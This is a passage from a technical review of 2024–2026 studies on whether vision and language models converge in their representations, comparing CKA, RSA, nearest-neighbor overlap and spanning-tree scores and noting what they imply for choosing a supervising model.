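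Cui and colleagues argue that the damaged networks' Gram matrices match because both networks give similar representations to images with similar pixels. To remove this effect, they compute a Gram matrix from the raw pixels, find the multiple of it that best fits each network's Gram matrix, and subtract that multiple. The result can have negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix cannot have, so they drop those before computing CKA. The corrected score was 0.43 for the damaged networks and 0.72 for the working ones.

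A larger test compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on CIFAR-10 to see whether they scored clearly higher with each other than random networks did. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, 0% or 28% of 50 pairs passed with ordinary CKA, depending on how the random networks were made, while every pair passed with corrected CKA. From the fifth block on, pairs almost always failed with both versions, either because the correction assumes that the pixels have a simple additive effect or because networks trained on different classes really differ there.

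The choice of images also affected how well CKA ranked noisy copies of a network. Cui and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to one network and tested whether CKA rated each copy as clearly more similar to the original than the next noisier copy. When all the images came from one source, CKA separated the copies in 65% of cases. Across 19 sources, each with a different kind of corruption such as blur or low contrast, it did so in 18%. The correction raised these rates to 80% and 29%.

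The correction improved CKA most on text. The researchers trained a multilingual language model further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences, expecting it to drift farther from its starting point the more the language differed from English. The rank correlation between the similarity of the languages and the similarity of the models was −0.36 for CKA and 0.92 for corrected CKA. But the correction barely helped to predict behavior. For 50 image classifiers with different random seeds, the rank correlation between dissimilarity and the difference in accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 0.139 to 0.145.

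Removing the effect of input similarity makes sense when measuring what training added to two networks. It is less suitable when one model supervises another, because similar inputs can lead both models to make the same mistake. If both mistake a wolf for a husky because the photographs of the two animals have the same snowy background, the similarity of the pixels helped cause the shared mistake, and subtracting it hides part of the problem.

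### Many categories or one

Agreement about broad categories can also produce a high score. *Dogs aren't Cars*, which describes winning entries to a 2026 challenge on representational alignment, argues that CKA mixes this agreement with agreement about individual images. When the evaluation set covers many categories, agreement about categories dominates the score, and any two competent classifiers will agree about categories to some extent. An evaluation set that contains only dog breeds removes this part of the score and exposes differences in how architectures arrange the dog images.

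In that study, the models with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA. *Dogs aren't Cars* argues that small models can represent little beyond the categories their task requires, so their representations end up similar, while larger models can organize theirs differently. If so, a high CKA is a poor sign of convergence among capable models. The explanation is plausible, but low-capacity models may also share other properties that raise CKA, such as a few directions with very high variance.

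In the earlier example, CKA between the two models was 0.93 on photographs from 16 categories, but debiased CKA would be about zero on photographs from only one of those categories.

Categories can dominate CKA because their variance is concentrated in a few directions, not because there are many of them. If the example had 1,000 equally distant categories, with half of the variance still between categories and the other half in the same 200 unrelated directions, CKA would be only about 0.17, because the category variance would be spread over 999 weak directions. Real categories are not equally far apart; dogs are closer to wolves than to cars. A few broad contrasts, such as animals against vehicles, can therefore account for much of the variance and most of the score.

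### Does similarity on one dataset predict similarity on another?

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, ran the broadest test of whether similarity between models carries over to new images. They computed CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, ranging from everyday objects to textures and medical images. They then correlated the model pairs' scores between every two datasets. A high correlation means that model pairs that are relatively similar on one dataset tend to be relatively similar on the other.

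The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the scores on one dataset account for a little more than half of the variation in the scores on another. The scores themselves changed more than their order did, especially for model pairs with middling average similarity. A CKA of 0.5 on one dataset is therefore a weak guide to the same pair's CKA on another, though the ranking of model pairs carries over fairly well.

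The rankings from aircraft photographs and two collections of medical images differed from nearly all the others. A developer who wants a supervisor for medical images should therefore not rely on a score from everyday photographs.

The training objective affected how consistent similarities were across datasets more than architecture or model size did. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, were the most consistent, and those between supervised classifiers and models trained on images paired with text were the least. The image-text models were the most similar to each other on individual datasets, so the models with the highest similarity were not those with the most consistent similarity.

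Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions push a model toward particular categories, and that the resulting features work less consistently on images outside those categories. They also suggest that the difference could arise because researchers usually take self-supervised features from a layer that may lie farther from the model's final task. Only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets, so the comparison partly confounds training objective with training data.

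Ciernik and colleagues also compared CKA with differences in accuracy. On ImageNet, which covers many kinds of objects, the two were only weakly related, and many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. On datasets with a single kind of object, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, and no pair of accurate models had dissimilar ones. They suggest that models can use many different clues to classify varied photographs, such as the background, but need particular features to tell one flower from another.

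This result is less encouraging for supervision than the one with dog breeds. Narrow evaluation sets may expose disagreement between models in general, but models that are good at a narrow task may still resemble each other. Neither result shows whether those models make the same mistakes.

### From 1,024 candidates to 15 million

Neighbor overlap depends on the number of inputs as well as their content. An input's nearest neighbors can only come from the evaluation set, and a small set may contain no very close ones. Koepke and colleagues argue that this happened in the cross-modal experiment of Huh and colleagues, which used only 1,024 image-caption pairs. With so few pairs, an input may have the same nearest neighbor in two models because the set contains no close match in either.

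The paper gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a small pool, both models may pick the only other car. In a large pool, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model can find a caption that names the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they no longer match.

To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and enlarged the pool from which each query's neighbors were drawn. They used 1 million pairs from Wikipedia and then 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. They mainly compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. They removed duplicates, since two copies of one image would be neighbors in any model.

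When the pool grew from 1,024 candidates to 15 million, overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k=10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k=1. An overlap of 0.008 means that if each model retrieves ten neighbors per query, the two share about one neighbor for every twelve queries. Most of the matches remaining in the large pools were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as the same picture with slightly different edges.

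Although the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, agreement grew relative to chance, from about 14 times the chance level with 1,024 candidates to about 12,000 times with 15 million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would have the same neighbors in a pool of any size, so an overlap below 1% is far from convergence, however unlikely it is by chance. Both points are right, because the models have something in common but it rarely determines which ten images out of 15 million are nearest.

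Overlap between models of the same kind of data was much more stable across pool sizes. At k=1, overlap between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and overlap between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. These are easy comparisons because models in one family share much of their training. Overlap between DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which was trained differently, was lower but still more stable than overlap between images and text.

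Koepke and colleagues then kept k at 1% of the candidate pool, and image-text overlap stayed stable as the pool grew. With 1 million candidates, k is 10,000, and two sets of 10,000 neighbors can agree if both models put cars near other cars. Huh and colleagues had found that stronger language models overlap more with vision models. In the pool of 1 million, this trend disappeared at k=10 and returned at k=10,000.

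They also tested several other explanations for the fall:

- Choosing the best pair of layers again at every pool size did not prevent it.
- Replacing the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores, but they still fell as the pool grew.
- Other vision and language models showed the same pattern, including CLIP's image encoder, which had trained with captions.
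- Comparisons of text with video and of text with audio, with up to 100,000 candidates, showed it too.

The result changes how to interpret Gröger and colleagues' conclusion, based on calibrated scores, that capable models converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships". Their neighborhoods also covered about 1% of a small evaluation set. Koepke and colleagues argue that neighborhoods of this size mostly reflect broad categories, so the overlap that remained after calibration was hardly local.

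### Several captions for one image

The original experiment also gave each image one caption, although many captions can describe one image and one caption can fit many images. Koepke and colleagues tested how this affects overlap, using a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. They added the extra captions or images step by step and computed overlap between the same two models.

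Adding captions lowered nearest-neighbor overlap at k=10 from 0.110 to 0.008, and adding images lowered it from 0.119 to 0.012. CKA and RSA barely changed. CKA stayed between 0.47 and 0.50 with added captions and between 0.63 and 0.66 with added images. Neighbor overlap also fell on real Wikipedia data with five captions per image or five images per caption.

The cause is how neighbor overlap counts matches. When an image has 11 captions, the ten nearest neighbors of one caption can be the other ten captions. The image can't be its own neighbor, so its ten nearest neighbors in the vision model are all other images. The overlap is then zero even if both models represent the scene perfectly.

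Koepke and colleagues therefore treat this fall as a flaw in the measurement. They also computed a version of neighbor overlap that compares all inputs within a fixed radius and counts captions of one image as a single item. This version stayed stable, so the experiment is weak evidence against convergence, but it gives good reason to check an evaluation set for groups of near-equivalent inputs before interpreting neighbor overlap.

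### Coarse and fine structure on ImageNet

Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet to find out what images and text have in common, because its class labels make it possible to separate differences between classes from differences within them. They had an AI model write captions of various lengths for the photographs. They used the agreement between two vision models as a ceiling for the agreement between a vision model and a language model, and they calibrated all scores by shuffling.

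Image-text agreement reached 83–92% of this ceiling in CKA but only 51–58% in RSA. The RSA score here is a rank correlation, so unlike CKA, it depends only on the order of the distances, not on how much they differ. The same models can therefore look nearly converged or only about half converged, depending on the score.

Koepke and colleagues kept only the strongest directions of each model to find where the agreement lies. The top three accounted for about 30% of the variance and 80% of the weight in CKA. With these three alone, RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B was 0.75. Adding the other directions lowered RSA to 0.55, while CKA changed by 0.01.

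When Koepke and colleagues did the same with two vision models or two language models, RSA fell by at most 0.02, so the weaker directions were not just noise. Their structure is similar among vision models and among language models, but it differs between the two groups.

Agreement improved as captions lengthened to about 100 to 250 words, then leveled off, and even 500-word captions did not close the gap. This makes missing detail in the captions a less likely explanation for the gap but doesn't rule it out, since even 500 words omit most of what is visible in a photograph.

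Relative to the agreement between vision models, image-text agreement was about as good within classes as between them, so the contrast between coarse agreement and fine disagreement is less clear than these results suggest. Within single classes, image-text RSA reached 77–85% of the vision-vision ceiling. For the arrangement of class averages, image-text RSA was 0.79 and vision-vision RSA was at least 0.94, a ratio of at most 84%. The test with the strongest directions supports Koepke and colleagues' claim better than this comparison does.

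### Why a larger pool compares shorter distances

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues explained the fall in overlap differently. When k is fixed, an input's nearest neighbors are closer in a larger pool, so the score compares the models at shorter distances. They conclude that the fall comes "at least partly" from this change of scale. Their argument builds on the theorem about inputs that cross the boundary of a neighbor set, and an example with made-up numbers shows how it works.

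1. Take one photograph, and suppose that its ten nearest neighbors in model A lie within a distance of 0.8. This distance is the boundary.
2. Model B places the same inputs at slightly different distances. Suppose that the difference is 0.04 on average, in either direction. Some inputs just inside the boundary move out, and some just outside move in. Inputs far from the boundary stay on their side.
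3. The number of replaced neighbors therefore depends on how crowded the boundary is. If the images vary in ten independent ways, the number of inputs within a distance r grows as r¹⁰. At the boundary, there are then about 125 inputs per unit of distance. About half of 125 × 0.04, or 2.5 neighbors, are replaced, and overlap is 0.75.
4. Now make the pool 1,024 times as large. The ten nearest neighbors lie within 0.4, because halving the distance reduces the number of inputs by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The boundary is twice as crowded, with 250 inputs per unit of distance. The same difference of 0.04 replaces 5 neighbors, and overlap falls to 0.5.
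5. If k also becomes 1,024 times as large, the boundary stays at 0.8. A quarter of the neighbors are replaced, as in the small pool, and overlap is again 0.75.

The two models did not change between the small pool and the large one. The distances they produced differed by 0.04 in both pools, but that difference had a larger effect in the large pool.

The outcome depends on how disagreement changes at short distances. If the disagreement stays the same size, as in the example, overlap eventually falls to zero. If it shrinks in proportion to the distance, to 0.02 at a distance of 0.4, overlap stays at 0.75. If it shrinks faster than that, overlap rises toward 1. Shi and colleagues conjecture these three cases and support them with an informal derivation. They prove only the link between crossings and replaced neighbors.

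Koepke and colleagues confirmed that neighbors get closer as the pool grows. Between the pools of 1,024 and 1 million, the average cosine similarity to neighbors at k=10 rose from 0.717 to 0.888 in DINOv2 and from 0.400 to 0.701 in OpenLLaMA. For representations of length one, the distance to neighbors therefore fell by roughly a third.

Shi and colleagues then measured overlap on 256 to 16,384 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned images. Across 15 pairs of a vision model and a language model, median overlap at k=10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the number of images grew. They summarized each type of pair by the slope of log overlap against the log of the number of images.

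| Models compared | Median slope | Change in overlap when the number of images doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M language models with different seeds | −0.01 | −1% |
| Different vision models | −0.21 | −14% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | −33% |
| Unrelated models (chance) | −1.00 | −50% |

Part of the cross-modal slope comes from chance, which accounts for 0.039 of the 0.091 score at 256 images. Subtracting chance from the scores at both ends leaves a slope of about −0.46, still much steeper than for vision models. When k was the same fraction of the evaluation set (k/n), overlap at k=10 and k=100 differed by at most 4%. Scores from different studies are therefore easier to compare when k/n is equal.

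Shi and colleagues also planned to test whether their crossing rule could predict overlap on new data better than two simpler methods. They didn't run this test because every way of estimating the needed quantities failed a preliminary check on synthetic data. Nobody yet knows how much of the fall in real models the rule explains, so they claim only that it explains the fall "at least partly".

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Koepke and colleagues also say that a larger pool makes the comparison finer, and a finer comparison can lower overlap only if the models' neighbors differ at that scale. The drop in overlap is therefore evidence that image and text models arrange close neighbors differently. The stable scores for Pythia models show that separate training runs do not always produce this difference.

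The fall in overlap doesn't show that the models agree only on categories. In the example, a modest disagreement of constant size would drive overlap toward zero in a large enough pool, even though the two models would still agree on much more than categories. The size of the fall depends on both how much the models disagree and how crowded the pool is, so the 0.008 figure doesn't measure how much they share. The evidence for coarse agreement has to come mainly from the ImageNet experiments.

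### Fine distinctions in a supervisor's work

Suppose a supervisor has to tell a correct proof from a copy with one invalid step. Any reasonable model places both texts near other proofs, and probably near proofs of the same theorem. Nearest-neighbor overlap with k=10 on 1,024 varied inputs mostly measures whether two models agree on such broad groupings. A developer can't infer from that agreement whether both models would miss the invalid step.

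A more relevant evaluation set would contain many such near-copies, with correct and subtly wrong answers to the same questions. The developer could then check whether the two models separate the same answers. A low similarity score still would not show that either model represents the errors, because the models may differ only in how they arrange answers by style or length.

The differences between image and text models are unlikely to appear between two language models, the more common pair in AI supervision. Koepke and colleagues compared six language models from different families on captions of ImageNet photographs. Within single classes, the models' RSA scores were between 0.94 and 0.98. The models agreed closely on which captions of one breed of dog, for example, were most alike, so choosing a supervisor from another family would have added little variety even at that level of detail.

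## Surveys of pretrained models: does similarity rise with capability?

If capable models are converging, similarity scores should rise with capability across pretrained models. Huh and colleagues reported such a rise in 2024, and four groups re-examined it in 2026, partly or entirely on the same Wikipedia images and captions. Their conclusions conflict, sometimes because they used different scores and sometimes because they processed the same score differently.

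### Trends in 204 model pairs after calibration

Gröger and colleagues paired each of 12 language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with each of 17 vision models from five families, for a total of 204 pairs. For each pair, they took the highest score over all combinations of layers and calibrated it by shuffling the inputs. They correlated these scores with the language models' capability, using Huh and colleagues' ranking, which reflects how well each model predicts text.

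| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap, k=10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap, k=100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Squaring these correlations gives the share of a score's variation that is associated with capability. Calibration reduces this share from 74% to 20% for CKA but leaves it at about 70% for neighbor overlap. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

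All 204 pairs of vision and language models scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbor overlap, so the dispute is about whether similarity rises with capability. The pairs provide less evidence on that question than 204 independent pairs would, because all the variation in capability comes from only 12 language models.

Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the images with videos. Calibrated CKA showed no trend. Neighbor overlap rose with the size of the language model, but only for the two largest video models. Koepke and colleagues found a weaker trend with another video model and none between language models and an audio model, though the audio clips had very short captions.

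Gröger and colleagues go further, saying that models match on which inputs are neighbors but not on how close those neighbors are. Their evidence comes from Gaussian CKA, which has a bandwidth σ that sets how quickly a pair of inputs loses weight as the distance between them grows. At σ = 0.1, raw scores were near 1 and calibrated scores were near 0.

This test probably had little chance of finding agreement. Koepke and colleagues report that in DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between an input and its ten nearest neighbors was 0.717 on these images. For representations of length one, this corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.57. At σ = 0.1, the Gaussian function gives exp(−0.57/0.02) for that distance, which is less than a trillionth. Almost every off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is then practically zero, even for close neighbors, so the score hardly reflects their distances.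 At σ = 0.5, where neighbors affect the score, Gröger and colleagues found significant alignment that rose with model size at first and then leveled off.

### Newer language models and the old trend line

The language models in that survey all date from 2023 or earlier. Koepke and colleagues tested whether the trend continues in newer ones. They repeated the experiment with 55 language models, 19 from the study by Huh and colleagues and 36 more recent ones, such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. They measured each model's neighbor overlap with four sizes of DINOv2. They then used the 19 older models to fit a straight line relating overlap to benchmark performance, and used that line to predict the overlap of the 36 newer ones.

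To judge the predictions, they computed a generalized R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line) / (sum of squared differences from the newer models' average)

An R² of 1 means that the line predicts the new models' overlap perfectly. An R² of 0 means that it does no better than assigning every new model the average overlap of the new models, and a negative value means that it does worse. At −1.75, the line's squared errors add up to 2.75 times those of the average. This R² can be negative because it is not the square of a correlation coefficient.

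The table shows the averages over the four vision models. Koepke and colleagues also applied the line separately to recent base models, which are trained only to predict text, and to models trained further, for example to follow instructions. These two groups include some additional models, so their sizes don't add up to 36.

| Benchmark | 19 older models | 36 newer models | Newer base models | Newer post-trained models |
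|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 | −1.11 |
| Wikitext (text prediction) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.48 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 | −3.61 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 | −4.55 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 | −12.54 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 | −11.01 |

The earlier trend of alignment rising with capability partly continues on HellaSwag and Wikitext, but not on the other four benchmarks, which test reasoning and knowledge. Koepke and colleagues conclude that alignment with vision models is leveling off as language models get better at reasoning.

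A negative R² doesn't by itself show that overlap levels off. For example, if three new models have overlaps of 0.13, 0.14 and 0.15, and the old line predicts 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17, each prediction is 0.02 too high. The squared errors add up to 0.0012, compared with 0.0002 if the average overlap is used as every prediction. R² is therefore −5, although overlap still rises with capability as fast as before. R² also becomes more negative when the new models' overlaps are close together, because the denominator shrinks. The evidence for leveling off therefore comes from the plots, in which models that outperform the strongest older model don't have higher overlap.

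The evidence that the trend partly continues on HellaSwag and Wikitext is also weaker than it looks. R² is positive for the newer models together but negative for base models and post-trained models separately. The fitted line may therefore reflect a difference between the two groups more than a rise within either. Recent models also score so high on HellaSwag that it hardly separates them.

Koepke and colleagues found that further training doesn't account for the failure, because it also occurs among base models. The failure isn't specific to neighbor overlap either, since R² for the newer models was also negative on all six benchmarks with calibrated CKA and calibrated RSA. However, CKA showed little trend even among the 19 older models, where the line explained only 5% to 32% of the variation. This is consistent with the 20% implied by the calibrated correlation from Gröger and colleagues.

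A vision model could limit how far overlap can rise, so overlap might plateau if only the language models improve. The plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, which makes this explanation less likely, but nobody in this dispute has scaled up both the vision and language models using the newest of each.

Koepke and colleagues argue that the short original captions also limit the scores that Gröger and colleagues could measure. With these captions, two language models from different families reached an RSA of only 0.75, whereas language-model pairs reached 0.92 to 0.99 with longer, generated captions. But the trend check used the same 1,024 original captions. A strong language model can't represent visual details that a caption leaves out, so the plateau may partly reflect the captions. In their other experiments, longer captions raised image-text agreement without closing the gap,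 but they didn't repeat the comparison of all 55 models with longer captions.

### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the comparison between neighbor overlap and CKA. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on distances. If only one of them shows a trend, either difference could be the cause.

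To separate the two, they needed a global score that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of connections that links all inputs without forming a loop. One way to build it is to go through all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest, connecting each pair unless a chain of earlier connections already links it. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 connections, called edges, and the score is the share of edges that two models' trees have in common.

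They then made both scores sensitive to distance. An edge or neighbor that the two models share no longer counts as 1 but as

weight = exp(−|ln(a/b)| / τ)

Here a and b are the distances between the two inputs in models A and B, each divided by the 90th percentile of distances in that model. The tolerance τ controls how much a mismatch between a and b lowers the weight. If a is 10% larger than b, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01.

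You et al. applied these scores to the same set-up of 204 pairs, with the same kind of calibration. Without distances, every pair scored significantly above chance on both neighbor overlap and tree overlap, and both scores tended to rise with model size. The two scores also ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968. They conclude that models converge on both global and local relations between inputs.

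Requiring distances to match lowered both scores by similar proportions. At τ = 1, neighbor overlap kept 86% of its value and tree overlap kept 83%. At τ = 0.1, they kept 39% and 35%, and at τ = 0.01, about 6% and 5%.

A stricter tolerance has to lower the scores, so these percentages depend on the choice of τ. As a rough estimate, if the distances of all shared neighbors differed by the same proportion, keeping 86% at τ = 1 would correspond to a difference of about 17%. Whether that counts as disagreement depends on what the comparison is for.

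You et al. therefore also tested whether the trend with model size weakens under a stricter tolerance. They measured the trend with a rank correlation, which doesn't change if all scores shrink by the same factor. The table gives the average rank correlation between size and calibrated score within model families.

| Tolerance τ | Language-model size, neighbors | Language-model size, tree | Vision-model size, neighbors | Vision-model size, tree |
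|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.36 | −0.17 |

All four trends weakened significantly between τ = 1 and τ = 0.0001, but the strictest settings are hard to interpret. At τ = 0.0001, a shared neighbor hardly counts unless its two distances agree to within a few hundredths of a percent, and less than 0.3% of either score remains. Random variation in a few chance matches could therefore hide a trend.

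The rows for τ = 1 and τ = 0.1 are more informative. In them, the trend with language-model size drops by nearly half, while the trend with vision-model size stays above 0.7. Larger vision models therefore still come closer to language models when distances have to match roughly, so the claim that distances don't converge holds better as language models grow than as vision models do.

You et al. found the same overall weakening when they compared cosine similarities instead of distances, when they estimated distances along the curved surface on which the inputs may lie, and when they tested 143 pairs of video and language models. They acknowledge that a spanning tree captures only one kind of global structure.

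### Most of a spanning tree is local

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues showed that the tree is a less global measure than it seems. If no two distances are equal, every minimum spanning tree contains the edge from each input to its nearest neighbor. The building procedure reaches that edge before the input's other edges, which are longer, so the input is still unconnected and the procedure always adds the edge. Since one edge can be the nearest-neighbor edge of at most two inputs, these edges make up at least half of the tree.

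In practice, nearest-neighbor edges make up much more of each tree. Shi and colleagues used 2,047 captioned images to build trees for 136 pairs of models, each with one vision model and one language model. Nearest-neighbor edges accounted for 84% to 85% of each tree and for about 88% of the edges that two trees shared. Tree overlap was only 1.2 to 1.3 times as high as neighbor overlap at k=1. It is therefore unsurprising that You and colleagues found a near-perfect rank correlation between their local and global scores.

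The 88% is only slightly above the 84% to 85% that any tree in the study contained, so it follows mostly from how the trees are built rather than from anything about the models.

In the worked example with six inputs, tree overlap does not reflect the global agreement that gives the two models a CKA of 0.90. Model A's tree has the edges p–q, q–r, r–s, s–t and t–u, and model B's has p–r, r–q, q–s, s–u and u–t. The trees share q–r and t–u, both nearest-neighbor edges, so their overlap is 0.4, close to the chance level of 1/3. The edge connecting the two clusters is r–s in A and q–s in B, so it counts as a mismatch even though both models place the clusters in exactly the same positions.

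Only the remaining edges of the tree, which join groups of near neighbors, could support a claim about global relations. Vision and language models shared more of these edges than expected by chance in 93% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, so there is some agreement beyond nearest neighbors. But Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this agreement grows with model size. In the BLOOMZ family, the trend was 0.57, with a p-value of 0.23 after correction for multiple tests.

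### How the choice of layers can remove the CKA trend

Shi and colleagues also questioned the result that started the dispute, the loss of the CKA trend after calibration. Their objection concerns the search for the best pair of layers. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, so the highest score after shuffling tends to come from the layers where that level is highest, which may not be the layers where the two models really agree.

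Suppose a small language model's highest CKA with some vision model is 0.40, and the highest chance level of any layer pair is 0.10. For a larger language model, these values are 0.50 and 0.30. Calibration lowers the small model's score to (0.40 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.33 and the larger model's to (0.50 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.29, which reverses their order. If the larger model's 0.50 came from a layer pair with a chance level of only 0.10, calibrating that pair with its own chance level would have given 0.44, and the larger model would have stayed ahead.

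Neighbor overlap does not have this problem because its chance level is the same for all layers. Calibration can therefore remove the trend in CKA but leave the trend in neighbor overlap, regardless of what the models have in common.

Shi and colleagues tested the objection on four families of language models. For each of 17 vision models, they computed the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with that vision model, then averaged the correlations across the vision models.

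| Language-model family | Sizes (parameters) | CKA trend, raw | CKA trend, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the three families where the trend vanished or reversed, the threshold (the highest chance level) grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew by 0.024 with each doubling of size and the threshold by only 0.006, so the trend remained. Shi and colleagues had wrongly predicted a drop for Pythia, but their account of the threshold did better. They forecast the threshold for each pair of models using only features of the individual models. Given the raw scores, these forecasts were enough to predict which of two pairs would score higher after calibration in 352 of 357 comparisons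 within Pythia, and all 352 predictions were correct.

When they compared fixed layers instead of searching, the trend in calibrated CKA kept the same sign in all four families, in the middle of the networks and at the last layer. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Another of their results weakens the case for any trend. On LLaMA-1, they also calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the highest score. They expected the trend to keep its sign, but it reversed, to −0.88. A mismatch between the best layers and the layers that set the threshold therefore can't be the whole explanation. The chance levels of the best-matching layers may also rise with model size.

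The fixed-layer result also depends on how researchers prepare the representations. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values. With clipping, and with the chance level subtracted, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap. When Shi and colleagues only scaled the representations to length one, the same trends became −1.00 and −0.92. A few very large activations, which are common in language models, may well be responsible for the reversal. Neighbor overlap had survived every calibration, but this routine preprocessing choice affects it as much as CKA.

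Debiased CKA could help to settle the matter, since its chance level is zero for every pair of layers, but the two groups' results are hard to reconcile. Shi and colleagues report that calibration changed the trend in debiased CKA by at most 0.06 in every family. Gröger and colleagues report that the correlation of "unbiased CKA" with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01. The second result is surprising if these are the same score. Shi and colleagues prove a formula that gives debiased CKA a standard deviation of about 0.0014 under shuffling with 1,024 inputs. Even after a search over layers, calibration should therefore subtract a small and nearly constant amount and leave the correlation almost unchanged. The groups summarize trends differently, one across all pairs and the other within families, but this alone wouldn't explain such a large difference in the effect of calibration. Until someone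 resolves the discrepancy, there is only weak evidence on whether CKA rises with capability.

### From weak to strong criteria

More broadly, Shi and colleagues propose sorting the competing claims by how much agreement they require. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. The table lists the criteria relevant here from weakest to strongest.

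| What must be the same in both models | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| The set of each input's k nearest neighbors | Neighbor overlap of 1 |
| Each input's ranking of all other inputs by distance | |
| A single ranking of all pairwise distances | Rank-based RSA of 1 |
| All distances, up to a constant factor | CKA of 1 |
| All distances | The ideal case described by Huh and colleagues |

A single ranking of all distances determines the spanning tree, because the procedure that builds the tree uses only the order of the distances. The tree and the neighbor sets don't determine each other, so two models can agree on either one and disagree on the other.

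The ordering shows why several of the claims are compatible. Models can share neighbors without sharing distances, so the conclusion of Gröger et al. doesn't contradict the trend in neighbor overlap that Huh et al. found. It contradicts only the inference from this trend to a common geometry, which treats evidence for a weak criterion as evidence for the strongest one. The results of You et al. are also compatible with this conclusion, because relations between inputs rank below distances in the ordering. So is the drop in overlap that Koepke et al. found in larger pools, because a fixed k sets a finer criterion there.

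On the original 1,024 images, Huh and colleagues found that neighbor overlap rises with capability, while Koepke and colleagues found that it levels off. Both used the same score with the same k, so the conflict comes from the newer models and the choice of benchmark, not from a difference in criteria. The ordering also doesn't settle whether CKA rises with capability. Shi and colleagues count layer selection and calibration as part of a criterion, which makes the dispute over CKA another difference between criteria, but a researcher still has to decide which procedure answers the question.

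Gröger and colleagues' argument that global convergence implies local convergence also holds strictly only in the limit of perfect agreement. All neighbors must match if CKA is exactly 1, but none has to if it is 0.90, as the six inputs show at k=1. At the scores that real vision and language models reach, either kind of similarity can rise without the other.

Shi and colleagues found that vision and language models differ in which inputs they place closer together, as well as in how they space them. They had tested whether a difference in spacing alone could reconcile the findings. If two models ranked all distances identically but one stretched large distances more than small ones, they would share all neighbors and spanning trees but could still have a low CKA. Shi and colleagues proved that this happens in a simple model of two learners with different training objectives, but it explained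 almost none of the mismatch between the pretrained models. When they fitted one model's squared distances to the other's, allowing any rising curve instead of a straight line removed only another 0.04% to 0.12% of the mismatch in the typical pair. The low neighbor overlap in the original study had already pointed to a difference in which inputs the models place closer together.

### Few families and no controlled cause

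A survey can show that similarity and capability rise together in a particular collection of models, but these collections contain few independent model families. The surveys by Gröger and colleagues and by You and colleagues use the same three language-model families. Two of the four families that Shi and colleagues studied have only three sizes each. The similarity scores of three sizes can fall in six orders, so even a perfect trend would arise by chance one time in six, and adding vision models doesn't change that. Koepke and colleagues covered 13 families, but these aren't fully independent, because the distilled DeepSeek models in their set build on Llama and Qwen models.

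Within a family, larger models are usually also deeper and wider, and they often train on more text, so a survey can't show which of these differences raises similarity. Benchmarks also measure overlapping abilities. A model that predicts text well tends to do well on science questions too, yet the old trend line partly held for one and failed for the other. A researcher who used only one of these benchmarks would have reported either that the trend continued or that it failed.

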